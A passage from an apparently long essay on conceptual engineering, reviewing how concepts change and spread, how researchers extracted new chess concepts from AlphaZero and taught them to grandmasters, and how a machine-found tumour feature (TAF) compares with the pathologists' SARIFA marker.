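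Neufeld begins with a tradition in psychology, going back to Eleanor Rosch, in which concepts reflect the features that people experience together. A category is useful when its members share features, so that P(feature | category) is high, and when those features are uncommon outside it, so that P(category | feature) is high. For example, you can expect a dog to have fur and a bark to come from a dog.

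This makes concepts hard to reform. Suppose a campaign persuades people to associate pit bulls with friendliness instead of aggression. If news reports, pictures and conversations keep pairing the breed with attacks, the old association will soon return. On this view, it would have been more effective to change the dogs themselves, or at least how they are covered.

Neufeld doesn't discuss planets, but the theory suggests why schools and planetary scientists came to use the word differently. Most people learn about planets from books, lessons and posters, and Neufeld counts testimony and pictures as part of the experience that shapes a concept. When publishers changed their lists of planets, they changed most of the evidence a child would ever get. Planetary scientists get their evidence from spacecraft, which have continued to find mountains, atmospheres and oceans on moons. Because of this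 evidence, they keep returning to a group that includes moons, despite the IAU's vote.

Neufeld's own conclusion is more hopeful, because concepts also contain beliefs about causes. In experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil, children and adults heard about a horse that doctors had altered and trained until it looked and behaved exactly like a zebra. They judged that it was still a horse. This suggests that people can give more weight to what they think lies behind appearances than to the appearances. The experiments didn't directly test conceptual engineering, because Keil didn't ask anyone to adopt a new definition.

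The same evidence can fit different causes. People who believe that pit bulls are dangerous by nature could come to believe that irresponsible owners make them so. They would still expect pit bulls to be aggressive, and the news would still confirm it, so they would have no reason to return to the old belief. But they would now want rules for owners instead of a ban on the breed. Neufeld thinks the most persuasive evidence comes from comparisons that hold other causes fixed, such as between different breeds with the same kind of owner. A bare definition offers no such evidence. If Neufeld is right, a teacher who explains why a small body cannot clear its orbit should do more to change a pupil's concept than one who just crosses Pluto off the list of planets.

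### What makes a concept spread in machine learning

Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, ask what it takes for researchers to adopt a revised concept. They think changing a research concept is easier than changing ordinary language, because a few influential papers or a new textbook definition can be enough. But the new concept must apply to roughly the same things as the old one and keep what the community regards as its central features. Researchers must also be able to operationalise it, or turn it into something they can compute or test.

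Grote and Huang's main example of success is a definition of intelligence that the researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Chollet argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled at it as they like. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of test problems that were fairly easy for people but hard for the machines of the time. The test later became the basis of a million-dollar competition. Grote and Huang credit the test with helping the definition spread, though they don't think having a test guarantees success.

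A worthwhile concept can still fail this requirement. Some researchers want a definition of fairness that covers combinations of characteristics, since the disadvantages that black women face are not just the sum of those that affect women and those that affect black people. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Ten characteristics with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, and many of them will contain too few people for a meaningful statistical test. Some methods deal with this by relaxing the fairness requirement for small groups, which are often the ones that most need protection. Another method guarantees every group a minimum standard of treatment but allows large differences above it. So researchers may have to weaken a concept to get it adopted, and the weaker version may not meet overseers' needs.

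Concepts can also spread from machine learning to a wider public. Grote and Huang's example is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data will barely affect what a system reveals. In its standard form, a procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data and any set of possible outputs *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

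Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Companies and governments have increasingly adopted this definition, partly because the two numbers give engineers and policymakers something definite to negotiate over. It has also helped widen regulators' concerns beyond break-ins to include private facts that someone could work out from published statistics. But precision is not always welcome in law. Grote and Huang note that European anti-discrimination law is deliberately general so that each country can adapt it, while someone training a model needs an exact measure of discrimination.

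The IAU's definition spread through schools even though it is hard to apply. It doesn't specify how clear a planet's neighbourhood has to be. A precise test seems to matter most to people who have to classify new things. Pupils don't need one, because the definition's footnote lists the eight planets. An astronomer who has just found a body orbiting another star can't look it up there, and that is the sort of case for which Margot and colleagues want a limit in kilograms.

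### Changing experts and changing a public

Neufeld expects a small group of experts to be easier to change than the public, as do Grote and Huang. Neufeld's example is Noam Chomsky, who proposed that linguists should use "language" for something internal to an individual's mind. That meaning now arguably dominates academic linguistics, though hardly anyone else uses the word that way. Members of a field read the same papers, and newcomers have to learn its vocabulary to take part.

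With "planet", though, schools adopted the new definition and some experts didn't. Whether a group adopts a new meaning may depend less on its size than on what its members use the word for. Planetary geologists used the older meaning in their work, and the new definition made that work harder to describe. Most schoolchildren only had to learn a list. Adults don't necessarily use the word as textbooks teach it, however, and Isaacman evidently expected a sympathetic audience.

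Most words that people use to judge AI differ from "planet" in this respect. A team of engineers with a shared purpose could agree in an afternoon to call whatever activates a certain feature a "falsehood". But their customers use the word for their own purposes and have learned its meaning from years of dealing with other people. They will keep encountering ordinary falsehoods every day, which on Neufeld's account would restore the old concept even if a campaign briefly displaced it. Whether anyone should try is a separate, moral question. In the meantime, a newspaper that quotes the team's figure will probably leave out the definition, and its readers will understand the word in its usual sense.

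## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Chess grandmasters should be the people most able to adopt a machine's concept. There are few of them, they gain directly from a better idea, and they can test it in their own games. The best chess engines also play far better than they do. One of these engines, AlphaZero, learned only from games against itself, so nothing in its training required it to group positions the way people do.

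Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar to human players. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on its internal activity and could read many human chess concepts from it. Schut, Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (first circulated as a preprint in 2023), wanted to find the concepts that people lacked and teach them to people. In terms of Kim's two circles, these concepts were in M but outside H, and teaching them would bring them into H.

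### From preferred lines to a concept vector

AlphaZero uses a neural network to identify promising moves and estimate who is winning. Its search then uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that the network represents it as a direction in its activity. To find concepts that underlie plans, they compared lines of play instead of single positions.

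Take a position where the search prefers one line and rates another clearly lower. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activity at some layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity after *t* moves of the worse line. A vector *v*, which is a list of weights, gives every position a score *v* · *z*. Schut and colleagues look for the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ (the sum of the sizes of its weights) such that

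*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

In words, the preferred line has to contain at least as much of the concept as the worse line at every step. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, so that the vector contains little that is irrelevant. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality at no cost, so a working version has to require some positive gap.)

Many different vectors will separate one pair of lines. To narrow them down, the researchers add worse lines that branch off later, such as after one or two moves of the preferred line, and each branch adds more inequalities. When a plan is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. If two lines score about equally in the search, they drop the pair, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

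The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's own games, choosing ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing positions this way favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

This method requires no human labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a vector stands for a single idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may rest on several concepts, and that they would miss any concept the network doesn't represent as a direction.

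### Choosing concepts that are teachable and new

A vector can fit the position it came from without representing anything in other positions. To check for this, the researchers collected "prototypes" of each candidate concept, other positions whose preferred lines satisfy the same inequalities. They then tried to teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and counted how often the two chose the same move on the others.

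The student learned the concept more slowly from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. However, a student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than a student trained on random positions, so the prototypes may have improved its chess in general as well as teaching it the concept.

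The test for novelty compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and, for each set of games, worked out the main directions in which the activity varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of the human directions, and from *k* of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is

(error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions),

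where the error is the squared distance between the vector and the best reconstruction. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than two candidates in a hundred passed both tests.

Here, "novel" means only that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than a sample of grandmaster games does. An idea could therefore count as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that a discovered concept may be closely related to general ideas players already have, such as sacrificing material, but argue that its use in a particular kind of position can still be new.

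### Four grandmasters before and after teaching

The researchers then turned to four of the world's best players, all of whom have held world titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published results don't reveal who got which score. Each player worked on three or four concepts, in three phases:

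- Before teaching, the player looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept.
- During teaching, the player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
- After teaching, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including repeats. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them.

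| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which is what a score of 7 out of 16 would give. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

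Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12 and call it statistically significant, but the standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and no set of whole-puzzle changes matching these totals gives a standard error below about 0.3. That puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still fairly strong evidence. A cruder test counts only whether each score rose or fell, not by how much. If teaching had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would go up about 5.5% of the time. So the improvement is probably not just luck, though the study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

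### Whether the teaching caused the improvement

The bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the student network with one trained on random positions, but they did not show some of the players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then give them the same final puzzles. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just learned what kind of move tends to solve these puzzles. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles in which the natural move is often wrong has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next one.

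Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have been primed to look for non-obvious moves, but reply that players at this level do so routinely and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. That is plausible, but these players missed three quarters of the first set of puzzles, so they had plenty of room to benefit from a hint. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two rounds prevents a deliberate difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles per concept in each round, one round could easily have been harder by chance.

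An experiment outside chess did have a proper control group. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The players were split into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight, and each generation after the first learned from players in the previous one. In half the populations, the first generation included three machines that had found the best strategy. The other half were all human, and only one of their 600 players discovered it. People learned the strategy in all 15 populations that started with machines, and it survived to the last generation in nine of them. Practice alone can't explain the difference, because the human-only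 populations had just as much of it.

This makes it more plausible that people can learn a strategy from a machine and keep it. But the strategy, "accept early losses", seems much simpler than AlphaZero's concepts, and about 30% to 50% of players in the populations with machines could write it down.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 (White's ninth move, bishop to e3), a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7, so White seems to have gained nothing.

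Schut and colleagues give a continuation that shows why the pawn matters. Once the bishop is back on e3, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen takes a pawn on d4. When Black's other knight jumps to g4, White captures it, lets a black bishop take the queen, and then takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

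A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and some moves later sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this too. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. Comments on other puzzles included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

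These comments show that strong players found the moves surprising and worth studying, but they are weak evidence that the players learned from them. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught two basic chess tactics to online workers, some of whom got only empty explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous". They conclude that most explanations, good or bad, make users more satisfied.

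The Lichess post argues that the grandmasters may not have lacked a concept. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and the pawn on h6 also has the more ordinary advantage of weakening Black's plan to advance the f-pawn. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* reports that players often see an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. The grandmaster may simply not have seen that the queen sacrifice worked. If so, AlphaZero was better at calculating, and studying its solutions would mainly have taught the players which lines to examine for longer.

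### A concept, a set of examples or a habit

Schut and colleagues say that the concept behind these two puzzles "seems to exploit" an opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description also fits many other good moves, and they concede that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They also drew a graph that connects the new vector to vectors for known concepts, including White's control of space and recapturing pieces. This helps a little, but many plans involve both.

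The study tested only whether the players could use a concept to choose a move, not whether they could use it to classify positions or draw inferences. The players improved on positions they had not seen, so they hadn't just memorised the answers. They may have compared each new puzzle with examples they remembered, or formed a general habit of asking whether a quiet move would improve a piece before attacking, either of which would raise their scores.

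A sorting task would help to tell these apart. A player would get a mix of new positions, some from the taught concept and some from other concepts that also have surprising solutions, and would pick out the ones that belong to the taught concept. A habit of looking for quiet moves would not help. Another useful test would include positions where the natural move is best, since a habit of distrusting natural moves would lower the score. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, we also don't know whether two people taught the same concept would group positions in the same way.

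Schut and colleagues taught the players the concepts through examples, without labels, to avoid the need for a shared language. They say that such a concept is hard to label without oversimplifying it, but allow that a truly new one may need a new term. Kim and others later proposed coining such terms.

Players have named other ideas of AlphaZero's, such as the "march of the rook's pawn", in which it pushes the pawn at the edge of the board to h6 to restrict the enemy king (Press and Golubev, 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*). People found this pattern by studying AlphaZero's games, not its internal activity, and anyone can see it on a board. Because the pattern has a name, a coach can tell a pupil to watch for it, and two players can disagree about whether it works in a given position.

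Having a word for a concept matters for oversight. A grandmaster who finds more of AlphaZero's moves benefits even without a word for what they learned. But an overseer who could sense that a model was following a certain kind of plan, and couldn't say which kind, couldn't write a rule about it or explain a decision to anyone else. Pathologists who learned to recognise a feature that a machine found did have a name for it.

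### Human concepts in the layers of a chess model

Researchers found many familiar concepts in AlphaZero alongside the unfamiliar ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined where in a network familiar concepts can be detected. They studied an 18-layer model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge).

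Lomasov and colleagues' best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The probes, which were trained only on ordinary chess, did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but the figures they list for each concept and method fall by between 1 and 12 percentage points. They take the drop as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns, but it could also mean that the probes had learned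 patterns specific to ordinary chess.

The decline in probe accuracy across layers is hard to interpret. Two of the three kinds of probe read the model's activity only at the point where it evaluates its chosen move. Two of the six concepts involve advancing pawns on one side of the board, and the move alone may largely reveal these. Early layers are closest to the input, so high accuracy there may partly reflect how easy the concept is to read from the board and the move. Deeper layers have to produce a prediction and may drop information that isn't needed for it. The third kind of probe read the activity for the whole position, and its accuracy also declined with depth, although it was lower throughout.

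Lomasov and colleagues found only that six human concepts were harder to read in the model's deep layers. They did not identify any alien concept there. Their finding also doesn't show how concepts change with skill, because the model uses its early and deep layers together for every move, and they did not compare weak models with strong ones.

Human concepts may fade in the deeper layers of some chess models but persist in others. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that AlphaZero represents the advantage of having both bishops most clearly in its middle to late layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation inside another engine, Leela Chess Zero, and found tactical considerations that people could understand and check.

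### What it costs to insist on human concepts

Someone who interprets a chess model using only human concepts will miss some of the reasons for its moves. In the first round, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. But the researchers looked for positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the gap between the grandmasters and AlphaZero would surely be smaller in most positions.

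Press and Golubev measured how well named ideas account for a chess engine's choices by asking language models why Stockfish rated one move above another. Each answer had to be a motif, such as a material advantage, written as a short program that returns true or false for any position. They tested each motif on unseen positions from the better line, from the worse line, and from near misses in which a later weak move had lost the advantage. The motif's score was the lowest of its three accuracies. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% when it first built a library of motifs, checked against 200,000 positions. Both averages are below the roughly 35% expected from tossing a coin for each position.

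Poor selection explains some of this apparently serious failure of human vocabulary. Choosing the best motif for each position with hindsight, from those selected by eight language models, raised the average to 66%. Press and Golubev do not claim that their motifs reproduce the engine's own reasoning, and a motif can help a player even if it does not. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations drawn from the libraries in about 60% of 232 choices, although the margin of error includes an even split.

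Training a model to use human concepts might have a different drawback, because the model could play worse. Lomasov and colleagues suggest training that preserves human concepts in the deeper layers, but they did not try it, so we can't tell from their results how much strength, if any, the model would lose.

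## A tissue feature found by machine and learned by pathologists

In the chess study, a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, can instead test a concept taken from a machine against what happened to the patient. They have done this with the tumour adipose feature (TAF), a pattern in which cancer cells lie close to fat, or adipose tissue. "Feature" here means a visible characteristic of tissue, not a direction in a model's activity. Researchers at Google Health and the Medical University of Graz found TAF while trying to explain a neural network that predicts survival in colorectal cancer.

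### From a risk score to a visible pattern

Doctors choose treatment for colorectal cancer largely by its stage, but patients at the same stage can fare very differently. In stage II, where the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small group of patients, and doctors struggle to identify them. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a network developed to rank patients in stages II and III by risk. The researchers used slides from 3,652 cases and trained the network on how long each patient had survived, without marking which patterns in the tumour mattered.

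They then tested it on two further sets of 1,239 and 738 cases, where its AUC was 0.70 and 0.69. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died of the cancer within five years has a higher risk score than one who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

To find out what the scores reflected, the researchers first tried nine standard facts about each case, such as the patient's age and how far the cancer had spread. These explained only 18% of the variance in the scores. So they built a new set of categories from the images:

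1. They cut the tumour regions into square patches about half a millimetre across.
2. They ran 100,000 patches through a separate network that others had trained to judge the similarity of ordinary photographs. This turned each patch into a list of numbers.
3. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the lists into 200 groups, so that patches that looked alike fell together.
4. For each case, they worked out the percentage *p*ₖ of patches in each cluster *k*, and fitted weights *b*ₖ so that *b*₀ + Σ *b*ₖ*p*ₖ came as close as possible to the network's risk score.

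The 200 clusters explained 73% of the variance in one test set and 80% in the other. Ten of them alone explained 57% and 61%.

The patches in one cluster had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest cluster. Patches where pathologists had marked cancer cells inside vessels, the riskiest of the known features checked, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who looked at typical examples from the cluster saw small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside a substantial amount of fat, and the researchers named the pattern TAF. The percentage of TAF in a tumour predicted survival almost as well as the whole network, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68. It also predicted survival among tumours in the same category for depth of growth, so it wasn't just a sign that the cancer had reached the fat around the bowel.

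However, TAF came from clusters produced by a network trained on photographs, not from inside the survival network. The regression shows only that tumours with more TAF tend to get higher scores, so the survival network might respond to something that usually accompanies TAF. Also, not every cluster is a concept worth learning. Pathologists described one of the ten most useful clusters as mainly "out of focus regions".

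### What the annotators learned

Five of the paper's authors, including two pathologists who specialise in tissue, tested whether people could recognise TAF. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then judged 200 new ones, half of which were TAF. The two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the other three got between 90.0% and 95.5%.

The test counted an answer as right if it agreed with the clustering algorithm, so it had the same limitation as the chess test. The results also suggest that the pathologists had learned a slightly different grouping. One disagreed with the algorithm on 26 patches and the other on 19, but they disagreed with each other on only 13, so they must have given the same "wrong" answer on 16. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect two or three such patches. Wulczyn and colleagues had allowed for this, noting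 that some patches in the cluster might lack the pattern that pathologists saw in it.

### The test on new patients

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reported a test of TAF without a machine. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience of gut pathology, examined glass slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing which patients had died. They had trained by discussing the original examples, studying larger images at several magnifications, and practising on older cases from the hospital until they applied the category the same way.

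Each pathologist rated TAF in every case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread. They gave the same rating in 72% of cases. When the only question was whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Most cases are not widespread, so two people could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.69. For cancer cells in vessels, which pathologists have been reporting for much longer, L’Imperio and colleagues cite values of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides.

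The patients' records supported the concept. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). This comparison makes no allowance for other differences between the groups. To allow for them, the researchers estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people in two groups die. In the usual model, a patient's death rate at time *t* is

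*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …),

where *x*₁ might record widespread TAF and *x*₂ the stage. The hazard ratio for TAF is then exp(β₁), with stage held fixed.

After adjustment for stage alone, patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of those with none (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Adjusting for age, sex, grade and several other variables as well lowered the ratio only slightly, to 1.79 (1.14 to 2.81). Smaller amounts of TAF made no clear difference, with stage-adjusted ratios of 0.91 for unifocal and 1.00 for multifocal TAF, but these estimates are imprecise because the groups had only 26 and 31 patients. The evidence from Monza is therefore mainly about widespread TAF, and it comes from one hospital and two readers who helped to write the paper.

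### A similar marker found without a machine

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described a very similar marker from their own experience at the microscope. They called it SARIFA, for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, in at least one place along its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. The Augsburg group published SARIFA in 2021 and says the two ideas arose independently, though a preprint describing TAF, *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer using Deep Learning* (2020), was already public.

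In 2024 Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, who included members of both groups, compared the markers in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They found SARIFA in 117 (66.9%) of 175 published TAF patches. It appeared in all 25 patches nearest the centre of the cluster and in none of 125 patches from outside it. In most of the TAF patches without SARIFA, tumour cells lay near fat but something separated the two. In a few, the algorithm had apparently grouped inflammation or nerve tissue with cancer cells.

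The researchers then studied 207 patients from a public American collection. Of the 138 whose tumours were SARIFA-negative, 45 had TAF, and their survival was not significantly shorter than that of the other 93. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact with fat, rather than closeness to it, may account for most of the difference in survival. That is plausible but far from settled, because 45 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and their overall survival did tend to be shorter (p = 0.22).

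Other studies have tested SARIFA on many more patients than TAF. Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, examined advanced tumours from three German hospitals. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, tested it in two Finnish cohorts, independently of the group that proposed it. The hazard ratios below are for death from colorectal cancer:

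| Study | Marker | Little or no adjustment | Full adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L’Imperio and colleagues, 258 patients | Widespread TAF | 2.29 (for stage only) | 2.19 (1.01 to 4.75) |
| Foersch and colleagues, 1,298 patients | SARIFA | 3.72 | 1.73 (1.37 to 2.19) |
| Tapiainen and colleagues, 1,063 patients | SARIFA | 3.56 | 1.75 (1.35 to 2.25) |
| Tapiainen and colleagues, 771 patients | SARIFA | 3.72 | 2.09 (1.43 to 3.05) |

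Full adjustment roughly halves the ratios for SARIFA because SARIFA-positive tumours also tend to be more advanced and to have other known high-risk features. The adjusted ratios measure what SARIFA would add to an existing pathology report. The figures don't show that TAF is the better predictor, since the studies differ in their patients and adjustments, and the interval for TAF includes all three adjusted estimates for SARIFA.

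### One concept or two

If a concept is a way of grouping things, TAF and SARIFA are different concepts, because about a third of the TAF patches fall outside SARIFA. People can also learn TAF's wider boundary. Reitsam and colleagues found SARIFA in 63 of the 100 TAF patches from the annotators' final test and in none of the 100 other patches. An annotator who looked only for direct contact would therefore have agreed with the algorithm on 163 of the 200 patches (81.5%), and all five annotators agreed with it more often than that.

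The concept may have shifted as it passed from the algorithm to the pathologists in Monza. Nine of the ten images that illustrate TAF in the paper on their work and its supplement show SARIFA, compared with 16 of 25 patches drawn at random from the original cluster. People picking clear examples for teaching may well choose ones with direct contact, and their pupils would then learn something closer to SARIFA than to the algorithm's grouping. If so, the Monza result would be partly evidence for SARIFA.

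The two concepts also differ in how much of the feature matters. A single spot makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, whereas only widespread TAF clearly predicted death in Monza. This may be because small amounts of TAF often mean only that the tumour is close to fat, which is harmless, while a tumour with a lot of TAF probably touches fat somewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Whether to keep both TAF and SARIFA depends on what happens to patients whose tumour cells are close to fat but don't touch it. If they do as badly as patients with contact, TAF has the better boundary, and SARIFA leaves out people at risk. If they do as well as patients with neither marker, the extra cases in TAF don't help predict outcomes. The existing evidence weakly favours SARIFA, which is also more exact, since nobody has specified how close to fat the cells must be to count as TAF. SARIFA would then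 be a good candidate for what Carnap called an explication, in this case of the pattern that the algorithm had grouped loosely.

Some evidence suggests that the algorithm and the pathologists were at least responding to the same part of the disease. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with TAF, as earlier work had found for SARIFA. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* that a different survival network also gives higher risk scores to tumours with either marker. But the match between models is loose. The 2024 comparison included 35 patches of a TAF-like pattern from a network that predicts spread to the lymph nodes, and only 11 of them showed SARIFA.

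### What survival can check

Survival is a useful check because neither the algorithm nor the pathologists decide it. The annotators could have learned to reproduce the cluster even if it had been worthless. In Monza, the concept would have failed the check if patients with widespread TAF had lived as long as everyone else. Survival can also help to choose between two boundaries for a concept, which agreement with the algorithm cannot do when the algorithm's own boundary is in question.

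A concept can predict death without identifying a cause, and different groupings may predict death about equally well. TAF could also help pathologists and still be a poor explanation of the survival network.

Even this outcome has to come from records. Wulczyn and colleagues took the cause of death from official codes, and L'Imperio and colleagues warn that they may have missed some cancer deaths because the files lacked documentation. Treatment affects survival too, and researchers looking back at old cases can't fully separate its effect from the tumour's. Still, people broadly agreed on what death is and that it matters before anyone trained the network, and they still do.

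### Why neither marker is routine yet

Pathology also avoids some of the obstacles that reformers met with "planet". Only a fairly small profession needs to learn the concept, and its members already learn new categories from example slides. In the Finnish study, eight readers, five of them researchers rather than pathologists, judged SARIFA in 30 cases with an average kappa of 0.80. Readers who disagree can look at the same cells together, as the German team did until it reached a consensus.

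No everyday word has to change its meaning either. TAF and SARIFA are new concepts with new names, and "tumour", "fat" and "stage" mean what they did before. Pathologists already report "tumour budding", meaning single tumour cells or clumps of up to four. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that the Augsburg group set SARIFA's minimum at five cells to keep the two concepts separate. In 2026, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, by Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, proposed the plainer name "tumour–adipocyte contact". The new name wouldn't confuse patients, because they had never used the old one.

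Even so, neither marker appears to have entered routine practice by 2026. The World Health Organization's current classification recommends that pathologists report tumour budding, grade and subtype for colorectal cancer, and Foersch and colleagues want SARIFA added to reports. In their 2024 comparison, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that pathologists used routinely. The Augsburg group says in its post *Why does direct tumor-adipocyte interaction matter in colorectal cancer pathology?* that assessing SARIFA takes about 20 seconds and adds almost no cost, but acknowledges that "widespread adoption" has not happened. So the main obstacle is probably not that the concept is hard to learn or use.

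A larger limitation is that the studies in the 2026 meta-analysis by Reitsam and colleagues all looked back at existing cases. The meta-analysis combined seven cohorts with 5,932 patients and found an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01). Reitsam and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow new patients. They also note that other markers of the tumour's edge predict survival well but still haven't entered clinical use.

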